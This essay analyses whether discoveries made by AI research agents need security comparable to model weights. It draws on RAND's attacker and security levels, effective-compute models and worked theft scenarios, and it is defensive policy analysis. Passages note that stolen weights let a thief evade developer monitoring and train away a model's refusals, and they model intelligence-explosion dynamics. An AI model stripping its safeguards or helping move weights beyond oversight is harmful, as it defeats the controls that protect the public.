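# Whether discoveries made by automated AI researchers need the same protection as the models' weights

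## What automated AI research produces and how it differs from model weights

AI companies now use AI agents to do part of their own research. These agents are programs built on a language model, and they can write code, run experiments and interpret the results with little human help. Their research produces techniques and know-how for building better AI, which a rival company or a hostile state might want to steal. These are a different kind of asset from the trained model, which companies already try to guard.

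A company might keep its best model on isolated servers, where only a few employees can reach the file. One of its research agents might then discover that presenting the training data in a different order cuts the cost of training the next model by a fifth. Anyone who had read the agent's summary could send that discovery in a text message. To decide whether the discovery needs the same protection as the model, the company first has to understand what kind of thing each one is.

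### Weights and findings

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. In the long first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the model text, measures how far off its prediction of the next word was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Further training, called post-training, turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions or works as an agent. Running the finished model to get output is called inference. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this, even without understanding how the model was made.

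A finding is any technique, result or piece of know-how about building AI that research produces, including the knowledge that something does not work. Someone who obtains a finding still has to train a model with it, or already have one that it improves. A finding stated in 200 characters takes up about 200 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or ten billion times as much.

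The term "automated AI researcher" is used in two senses. In the wide sense, it means any agent that proposes, codes, runs or interprets experiments on AI systems with little human help. OpenAI reserves the term for a more capable system, which it hopes to have by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached an earlier stage, the "automated research intern", which works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. The wide sense is the useful one for security, because an agent can discover something worth stealing without choosing its own research programme.

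### What a run of research agents leaves behind

OpenAI classifies its agents' work using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI. The taxonomy divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the results. Each phase can leave files behind, and the invented data-ordering project gives an idea of how many.

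A researcher asks an agent to test whether the order of the training data matters. The agent writes a change to the training code. This change is the most exact form of the finding, since another engineer could apply it without understanding it. The agent launches forty small training runs, each of which produces a log of its settings, its error at every step and any crashes. Thirty-seven of the orderings have no effect or make results worse, and three help. The agent writes up the result for the researcher and saves notes to its memory, a store of text that it or other agents load at the start of later sessions. Months later, the company trains a new model partly on transcripts of such projects to make it a better research assistant, and that model's weights may also contain some of the finding.

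The thirty-seven failures are valuable too, because a competitor who knew about them could avoid repeating them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes the case of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which gives some idea of what this kind of search costs. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and noted that the figure excluded earlier research and ablation experiments (runs that remove or alter one component to see what it contributed). Analysts have put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Hardware serves many purposes, so the gap does not measure what DeepSeek's failed experiments cost, but it suggests that the cost of a successful run is a poor guide to the cost of finding out how to do it.

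OpenAI's breakdown of agent activity suggests that someone who stole everything its agents wrote would get a lot of code and troubleshooting but little strategy. In January 2026, the agents mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, they were writing more of it, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what they wrote.

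Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding sessions. OpenAI offers this as anecdotal evidence that troubleshooting by agents has removed a bottleneck. It doesn't discuss a probable side effect, which is that advice colleagues once gave each other aloud, leaving no record, is now written in agents' transcripts, where it is easier to search and copy than when it was only in people's heads.

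### RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight

Most of what agents produce is of little use to anyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the part that might need protection "algorithmic insight" (some other authors say "algorithmic secret"). They define it as new techniques and know-how that "materially improve" AI systems, for example by making them more efficient, better at their tasks or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. It excludes model weights, raw datasets, computing power and machine-learning knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

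Failed experiments don't fit this definition well, because knowing that thirty-seven orderings don't work doesn't improve any AI system. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe their scope as all the know-how that could meaningfully accelerate AI progress if an outsider obtained it, and a well-kept list of failed experiments could do that. A company that used the narrower definition to list what it needs to protect would leave its experiment logs unguarded, so the broader one is safer, at least where agents run thousands of experiments and record every one.

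One guide to what counts as "materially" is the combined effect of such insights. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a given amount of computing can achieve 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as much after a year, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to a threefold annual gain in effective compute (computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it). A single insight will usually contribute far less, since many together produced that gain.

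RAND's researchers sort insights by the stage at which they apply. Training insights improve a model before or during its main training. The best-known example is the transformer, a network design that relates each word of a passage to the others and underlies nearly all of today's language models. Ways of cleaning training data are also training insights, as the invented trick with the data order would be. Post-training insights raise the abilities of an existing model, typically at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better in use. With quantization, for example, engineers store each weight in fewer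 bits, and going from sixteen bits to four cuts the memory the model needs to about a quarter.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues look at six properties to judge how hard an insight is to protect, since these categories do not determine that. Four of the properties concern security directly.

Discoveries differ in size and in how many people need access to them to do their jobs. One person can memorize a trick that takes a few sentences to explain and leave with it, whereas a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A small team can keep some secrets to itself, but every engineer who launches a training run would need to use a new order for the training data, and each additional person who knows it could leak it.

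Medium is the form in which an insight exists, and one insight often exists in several forms at once. After one project, the data-ordering trick exists as a code change, log files, a write-up, a note in an agent's memory and something the researcher knows. A thief needs only one of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore decline to match particular safeguards to particular kinds of insight. Observability is the degree to which outsiders can work out the insight from the product. Rivals could easily notice the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, once such models were on sale, but a subtle change in training may leave no visible trace.

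Transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want an insight. A transferable insight works across many kinds of model, hardware or task. Shelf life depends partly on how soon a better technique replaces the insight and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. Some insights give an advantage for only weeks, others perhaps for years.

Model weights differ from research insights in nearly every respect. They are stored in a huge file, which a company can keep in a few places while customers use the model without access to the file. Someone who holds the file can adapt that particular model, but the file does not contain instructions for building the next one. For this reason, RAND's researchers think some insights are more valuable in the long run than any single model. An insight's importance also doesn't depend on its size, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see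 no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

The two assets also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Someone with access to a model's weights can learn some of the innovations that went into them. A model trained on research transcripts could reveal more, because it may be able to repeat them. A company that wants to protect its findings therefore needs to protect any such model as well.

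### How far AI research is automated

How fast this material accumulates depends on how much of the work agents do. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how this changed at the company. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any technology company. They then began copying snippets of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents could write and edit code on their own, sometimes entire files.

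OpenAI reports that before June 2026, agents across its research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Running time is a crude measure, because an hour spent watching a training run counts as much as an hour spent redesigning it.

Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out new estimates from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), dated 18 November. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Rates also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of the work of monitoring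 training runs for problems, and at 25% of the work of writing code for inference and for serving models to users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the doubling since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Researchers who have come to trust their agents may give them harder jobs, which would lower the success rate, or they may have learned which jobs to keep for themselves, which would raise it. Spending is clearer evidence that researchers find the agents useful. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents, though they did not actually have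 to make that choice.

OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A low success rate is only mildly reassuring for security, because an agent that fails after six hours has still written six hours of logs, and one that finishes a task with a person's help produces the same finding as it would alone.

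In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build their own successors. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models.

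Both statements can be true. "End-to-end" refers to the whole path from an idea to a finished model, and agents can speed up several steps without shortening the total time much if a slower step limits progress. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks at its own laboratory. Timing may also explain part of the difference. The October report accompanied Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after the fourth. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own. The October finding is stronger evidence because it is a measurement rather than a remark in a newspaper interview, though the remark is more recent.

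The disagreement over whether agents have sped up AI progress is about the pace of a whole laboratory, so it matters less than one might expect for the protection of individual findings. An agent could discover a training technique worth stealing in a year when the laboratory as a whole moved no faster than before.

### Five levels of attacker and five levels of protection

Security levels are defined by the attackers they should stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and matches each rank with a security level that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same attacker ranks and apply the scheme to insights. Weight security levels (WSLs) and insight security levels (ISLs) use the same numbers as the attacker ranks, so WSL3 should protect weights against an OC3 attacker, and ISL3 should protect insights against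 the same attacker.

| Level | Typical attacker | Approximate resources for one operation | What WSL or ISL of that number should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely stops such attempts |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely stops most of them |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but already has access | Likely stops them |
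| 4 | Leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Likely stops most of them |
| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | Could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

The attacker's budget rises unevenly, growing tenfold from level 1 to level 2 and from level 3 to level 4, but a hundredfold from level 2 to level 3 and from level 4 to level 5. The assurance is also weaker at level 5, where RAND says only that a claim of protection is plausible. The leading cyber powers can each mount level 4 operations more than 100 times a year.

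The levels for insights rest on the judgement of 20 experts, whom RAND consulted around a workshop in May 2025. They rated which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well the proposed defences would hold. The workshop took place about a year before agents at OpenAI began to outwork people, measured by running time. RAND lists internal AI tools among the emerging risks, but the experts gave their ratings when machine-written research was a much smaller part of what a laboratory had to keep secret.

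Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would probably take to protect a given insight against a given attacker, and leave the organisation to decide which insights deserve which level. They suggest that a company might reasonably hold its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it judges the weights to be the more likely target.

"The same protection" could therefore mean the same measures, with a company protecting its findings the way it already protects its weights, or the same level number, so that an attacker who cannot get the weights cannot get the findings either. The second requires more, because each insight level includes the measures of the corresponding weight level and adds others for code, documents, conversations and people. A company that has paid for WSL4 has covered only part of the cost of ISL4.

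## What a thief gains from findings, from weights and from both

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model right away, without doing any research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this an "immediate, deployable capability". They say an insight gives a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thief who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would not have obtained a model, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable.

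Weights attract thieves because models are expensive to train and cheap to run. Sella Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's reports, cited estimates in an interview that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo said that running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). A thief who runs the model privately also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals.

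Rodriguez asked whether the next generation of models would soon make a stolen one worthless. Nevo thought it depended on the thief's aim. In a contest between countries, newer models reduce the value of a stolen one, but the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been. Someone who wants to do harm needs only a model that is good enough, and it will still be good enough when a better one is released a few months later. If the same person stole findings instead, they would still have to train a model. A company that mainly fears misuse therefore has a good reason to protect its weights more strongly than its findings.

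The comparison is harder when the thief is a rival company or a state that wants to build better AI, because findings and weights can both speed up its research. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that weights alone reveal few research secrets, and that such a thief would mainly want an unreleased model that is good at AI research. Comparing the benefit of stealing such a model with the benefit of stealing findings requires a common measure.

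### Effective compute and how fast it grows

Effective compute provides that measure, because it counts better methods as extra chips. If a company has 10,000 chips and its methods need a third as much computing as last year's, its effective compute equals 30,000 chips running last year's methods. When a thief and its victim have the same number of chips, any gap in effective compute comes from the efficiency of their methods, and findings close that gap.

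The estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates it with a training run that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 and would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. The estimate is a historical average from years when people did nearly all the research, and it was always imprecise. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

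Ho now thinks efficiency is growing faster. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave Ho's best guess as about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is lower. It pools four sources to get 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Ho's estimate is about the computing needed to train a model to a given ability, while Tadepalli's is mainly about the computing needed to run one, because that determines how many automated researchers a laboratory can run.

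Followers may progress even faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that have reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute needed to match an existing level halves every two months. If that is right, a rival can often reach last year's abilities with much less compute and without stealing anything, and a stolen finding stays valuable for less time.

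Not all of this efficiency comes from secrets that a spy could steal. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Tenfold growth a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, but their designs don't look different enough to explain it. Better training data probably accounts for much of the difference, so a thief who copied every research note but none of the data would miss part of the gain.

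Some of the gain also appears only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older network design it replaced, in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A thief who trains smaller models than its victim would therefore gain less from the same finding.

### Five cases compared

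This example uses assumed numbers that nobody has measured at a real laboratory. A victim and a thief have equal computing power. The victim uses automated researchers, and its efficiency grows tenfold in a year, from 1 to 10. The thief relies mostly on people, and its efficiency grows threefold. The thief starts six months behind. At its growth rate, six months is a factor of √3, or 1.73, so its starting efficiency is 1 ÷ 1.73 = 0.58.

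A thief that steals the findings on the first day reaches the victim's level of know-how, but its growth rate doesn't change. If it steals the weights, it has no more know-how than before but gains a better research assistant, which the example assumes will raise its growth to fivefold. If it instead has a source who passes on each month's findings a month late, at the end of the year it has everything the victim knew after eleven months, which is 10^(11/12) = 8.3.

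| What the thief gets | Efficiency at the start | Growth over the year | Efficiency after a year | Victim's lead after a year | Lead in months at the victim's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 3× | 1.73 | 10 ÷ 1.73 = 5.8× | 9.1 |
| Findings, once | 1 | 3× | 3 | 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3× | 6.3 |
| Weights, once | 0.58 | 5× | 2.9 | 10 ÷ 2.9 = 3.5× | 6.5 |
| Findings and weights, once | 1 | 5× | 5 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2× | 3.6 |
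| Findings, every month | follows the victim | follows the victim | 8.3 | 10 ÷ 8.3 = 1.2× | 1 |

Stealing findings once and stealing weights once gain the thief almost the same amount here, but only because of the assumed fivefold growth. If the stolen model raises the thief's growth to some other factor g, the thief ends the year at g ÷ 1.73, compared with 3 after stealing findings. Stealing weights therefore gains the thief more only if g exceeds about 5.2.

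Growth of 5.2-fold is what the thief would normally achieve in eighteen months, so to reach that threshold in a year, the thief must use the stolen model to do research 50% faster. Stolen findings save the thief six months of work, and a model that makes research 50% faster saves the same amount over a year. Over two years, a 25% speed-up would be enough if the stolen model stayed useful that long. Over six months, the model would have to double the thief's pace.

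A stolen model might speed up research by more than half. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that multiplies its owner's research fivefold, which a thief could use to multiply its own. A fivefold speedup would have a much bigger effect than the fivefold growth in the table, because it would turn threefold yearly growth into 3^5, or 243-fold, growth.

Current models seem to be far from that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates how much each new model would have to help research for progress to start accelerating by itself. Anthropic would meet the condition if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the last two years of progress suggests that the real gain is smaller. A thief whose own model was one such step behind would therefore gain less than 15% from the newer one, well short of 50%, and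 would do better to steal findings. A thief with no comparable model would gain more from weights, but its methods would probably also be further behind, which would make findings more valuable to it too.

The timing of a theft also matters. In the table, every single theft happens on the first day, when the victim is 1.73 times ahead. After six months of tenfold growth, the victim is 3.2 times ahead, and a thief who takes the findings at that point erases the whole lead. The thief ends the year 1.8 times behind, closer than if it had stolen both the findings and the weights at the start. As a laboratory's research speeds up, a thief gains more by taking its unpublished findings, even if each finding is no more impressive than before.

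The monthly leak does the most damage in the table, even though the thief never takes the weights. A continuing leak lets the thief's methods improve as fast as the victim's, whereas a single theft gives the thief a fixed amount of knowledge that the victim then improves on. If the victim closes the leak after six months, the thief is still behind by a factor of only 2.2 at the end of the year, nearly as close as after a single theft of both findings and weights.

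Thieves could also steal weights repeatedly. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only one chance, because the company would tighten its security after discovering the theft, but also says it wouldn't be surprising if attackers got many. The example still shows that a company should ask how long a leak could go unnoticed as well as how much a thief could take at one time, even if findings don't always leak repeatedly and weights only once.

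### When research speeds itself up

The table fixes each laboratory's growth in advance. But automated researchers become cheaper and better as AI improves, so the pace of research depends on the level already reached. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argue that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They use a model of technological growth from the economist Charles Jones. In a simple form it reads:

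growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new discoveries become as the easy ones run out.

While people do the research, R is roughly the size of the staff. Once AI can do all of it, research effort depends on how many copies of the AI the laboratory can run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes this as L = CA, meaning that the amount of AI labour equals computing power times efficiency. Replacing R with C × A gives:

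growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Efficiency now affects its own growth. Researchers usually compare λ with β using the ratio r = λ ÷ β, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even with no new chips, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

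Most of the argument over an "intelligence explosion", in which AI compresses years of progress into months, is about whether r is above 1. Tadepalli collects published estimates, whose central values run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and adds a new one of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether r is that high. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability.

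A stolen head start is worth more when r is higher, because r determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose that two laboratories have equal computing power and fully automated research, that one is 1.73 times ahead, and that λ is 1. The leader's growth rate is about 10% higher than the follower's if r is 1.2, and about 30% higher if r is 1.9. If r is 0.83, the leader grows about 11% more slowly, and the follower gradually catches up without stealing anything.

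The equation also leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas, on top of what they need to run agents. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this need as one of the strongest objections to the idea of runaway software progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. Their answer depends on how they model the experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they have to.

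A laboratory also has to find useful things for all its agents to do at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two teams who make the same discovery have produced only one. However many engineers join a factory, they cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. Better ways of dividing and combining work let more agents work usefully at once, and Trammell gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents as an example. Such a system is a finding stored outside the weights, so a thief with only the weights might run a million copies of the model and still be unable to organise them as well as the victim does.

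### What each theft brings under feedback

In the equation, growth depends only on computing power and efficiency once research is fully automated. If a thief has as much computing power as the victim and steals both the findings and a model that can do the research, everything on the right-hand side is the same for both. The thief's efficiency then grows at the same rate as the victim's, with no further theft. If the thief needs a month to get the stolen model working, it stays a month behind. The table limited the thief to fivefold growth even with both assets. Under the equation, that limit is reasonable only if the thief is less skilled or has less computing power. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, mention the two assets together when they suggest isolated networks to keep "model weights or sensitive R&D outputs" from getting out.

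A thief that steals only findings gets the victim's methods but not its workforce, so its research effort is still limited to its human staff and whatever help its own weaker models can give. Its remaining problems are also harder, because it has just acquired the easier discoveries. If r is again 1.2 and λ is 1, stealing findings worth a factor of 1.73 lowers the growth rate of a thief that relies on people by 37%. If the thief was growing threefold a year before the theft and its staff stays the same size, the benefit of the theft shrinks from 1.73 to about 1.4 times within a year.

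With weights alone, the thief has the automated researchers but lacks the latest methods. If the stolen model can do all of the research, and the thief has as much computing power as the victim, the thief can use the model to rediscover them. On the same assumptions, with the victim initially growing at a tenfold yearly rate, this takes about ten weeks. The thief can then train successors with methods as good as those the victim had at the time of the theft, and stay roughly ten weeks behind the victim.

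Full automation is doing a lot of work in that result, and no laboratory has it yet. Tadepalli's model shows what happens before then. It treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited computing power, research output cannot exceed the output of the human staff multiplied by

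(1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61. The limit is then about 6 times the output of the human staff when AI can do half the tasks, and 62 times when it can do four-fifths.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Using that share for α gives a limit of 1.03 in March and 2.2 in August. A thief with no AI help of its own could thus have raised its research output by at most 3% with a model of March's ability, and at most somewhat more than doubled it with one of August's. The share is only a rough estimate of α, but the value of weights as a research workforce should still rise slowly at first and then very steeply as AI takes over the last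 human tasks. Findings instead become more valuable as the victim's output grows and the thief falls further behind.

A thief with only the findings gets what the victim's automated researchers have already discovered, but has to make the next discoveries with its own staff and models. After a single theft, it misses the compounding that follows. If the leak continues, the thief keeps receiving the victim's new results, so it benefits from the compounding without having to reproduce it. Once the victim closes the leak, the thief's progress drops back to the pace of its own researchers.

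The exception is a set of findings that includes the method for training the research model. A thief with the means to follow that method could build its own automated workforce. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so this might not take much longer than the ten weeks a thief with only the weights would spend rediscovering the missing methods. Once the model was trained, the thief's research would start to build on itself, and preventing further theft would no longer stop it.

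## What limits the use of stolen findings

The comparison so far assumed that the thief had as many chips as the victim and could use every stolen finding on the day of the theft. Most thieves would have less hardware and incomplete notes, and would soon have discovered some of the findings anyway. These limits all lower the value of stolen findings, though sometimes by less than one might expect.

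### Too few chips

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. A thief without them could still sell the recipe to someone better equipped. Post-training and inference findings need much less computing power, so even a small team could use them to improve a model that anyone can download.

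Some findings are also less effective on less hardware. The study behind the threefold yearly estimate found that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to work out which inventions were responsible. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the reductions from all the changes since the older network design gives a factor of 21.7, but the model that combined them achieved a reduction of only 7.9. A thief who adds stolen findings to its own methods should expect a similar shortfall.

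The team then trained models of several sizes, up to 29 million weights, and extended the trends to about 10^22 operations, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. Later refinements to the transformer helped small and large models about equally, unlike the transformer itself. At the 2023 scale, the team could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed a factor of 3.7. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

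If the gain rises evenly between those two scales, it grows about 2.3-fold with each tenfold increase in computing power. A thief with a tenth of the victim's computing power would then get about 43% of the victim's efficiency gain, and a thief with a hundredth would get about 19%. Having less computing power would therefore make the findings much less useful to the thief, but they would still be well worth stealing.

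The estimate extrapolates a long way from tiny models, and the experiments left out data selection, reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. The two advances that depended most on scale are also public. If the methods laboratories now keep secret resemble the later refinements to the transformer, a thief with few chips would lose much less of their benefit.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts the MIT result but suggests another explanation, that developers looked for methods suited to bigger training runs because they were buying more chips every year. In the extreme case, it gives a model's ability as min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Suppose A and T are both 100 for the victim and 10 for the thief. Under the usual assumption that ability is A × T, stealing the victim's methods raises the ability of the thief's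 model from 100 to 1,000. In the extreme case it stays at 100, because the thief lacks the compute to use the stolen methods.

Laboratories with fewer chips have looked for different methods. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who says that Chinese laboratories cut the calculations behind the attention mechanism by an order of magnitude because they had less computing power. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion weights, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Findings like these would be very useful to a thief with little hardware.

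Dependence on scale can even make a finding more attractive to steal. Gundlach's team notes that a method that works well in large runs may look unimpressive in small ones, so a laboratory has to spend heavily to discover that it works. A thief who can afford one large run, but not the search for the method, avoids most of that cost.

A shortage of chips also limits how often a thief can train a new model. On 19 November, the United States began to require licences aimed at restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, told reporters that the company would expect a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. A thief in that position could use stolen findings less often, but would have a greater need for any that helped it do more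 with its remaining chips.

### Missing details

An agent's summary might state that saving the hardest documents until last makes training cheaper, but omit how the agent measured difficulty or how quickly it changed the mixture of documents. Details like these can determine whether a method works at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found very little difference, with the right settings, between stochastic gradient descent, a simple rule for adjusting weights, and Adam, a newer rule that researchers had long thought better. But Gundlach's team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with the simple rule when they processed more than 128 examples at a time. A thief who knew only that the simple rule was good enough might well have tried it, failed, and concluded that the tip was false.

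A finding may also work only with its owner's systems. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) mentions that progress might not spread to the rest of the industry if innovations are specific to one company's combination of models, hardware and agent software.

AI agents can supply some of the missing know-how, but in early 2025 they were not very good at it. In OpenAI's PaperBench test, from April 2025, agents had to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, researchers with doctoral training scored 41% after 48 hours of work, so even experts with a full paper had trouble.

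OpenAI now reports success rates on long research tasks that suggest agents have improved a great deal since then. Replication has also become a research subject of its own. *RECLAIM* (2026) is about whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) is about teaching them to do it.

A result from computer security shows what a thief could do with a model that is free to download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, another Z.AI model. The model was given security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and it produced working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. A fix shows which lines of code changed but not how to exploit the flaw, so the model had to work that out itself. A thief's agents would face a similar problem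 with a stolen change to training code.

Filling in the missing details of a stolen method is easier when agents can check their answers with little compute. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which agents repeatedly revise the training code of a small transformer and an automatic score judges each version. Someone reconstructing a stolen method is in much the same position, because they know the method exists and may know how much it should save, so agents can keep trying settings until the saving appears. If the saving appears only in a large run, every attempt takes a lot of compute, and the missing details protect the victim much better.

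Automated research also makes missing details less common, because a thief who gets an agent's code and logs along with its summary may have little left to reconstruct. A copied experiment folder is therefore more worrying than an overheard conversation, since a lack of know-how is less of an obstacle to using it.

### Rivals who get there anyway

Stealing a finding saves the thief only the time needed to learn it another way. Rivals also learn from publications, their own research and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation copies some of what a model can do without revealing how its developer made it. The effects of these routes are hard to separate because a laboratory can use all of them at once.

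Reasoning models are the best-known case. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 without publishing the training recipe or showing users the full reasoning. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, on 20 January 2025. An analysis that Epoch AI published that month found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also published its main method, so any laboratory could then read how to build a reasoning model. The method was to reward the model for correct answers to problems, such as those in mathematics, where a program could check the result.

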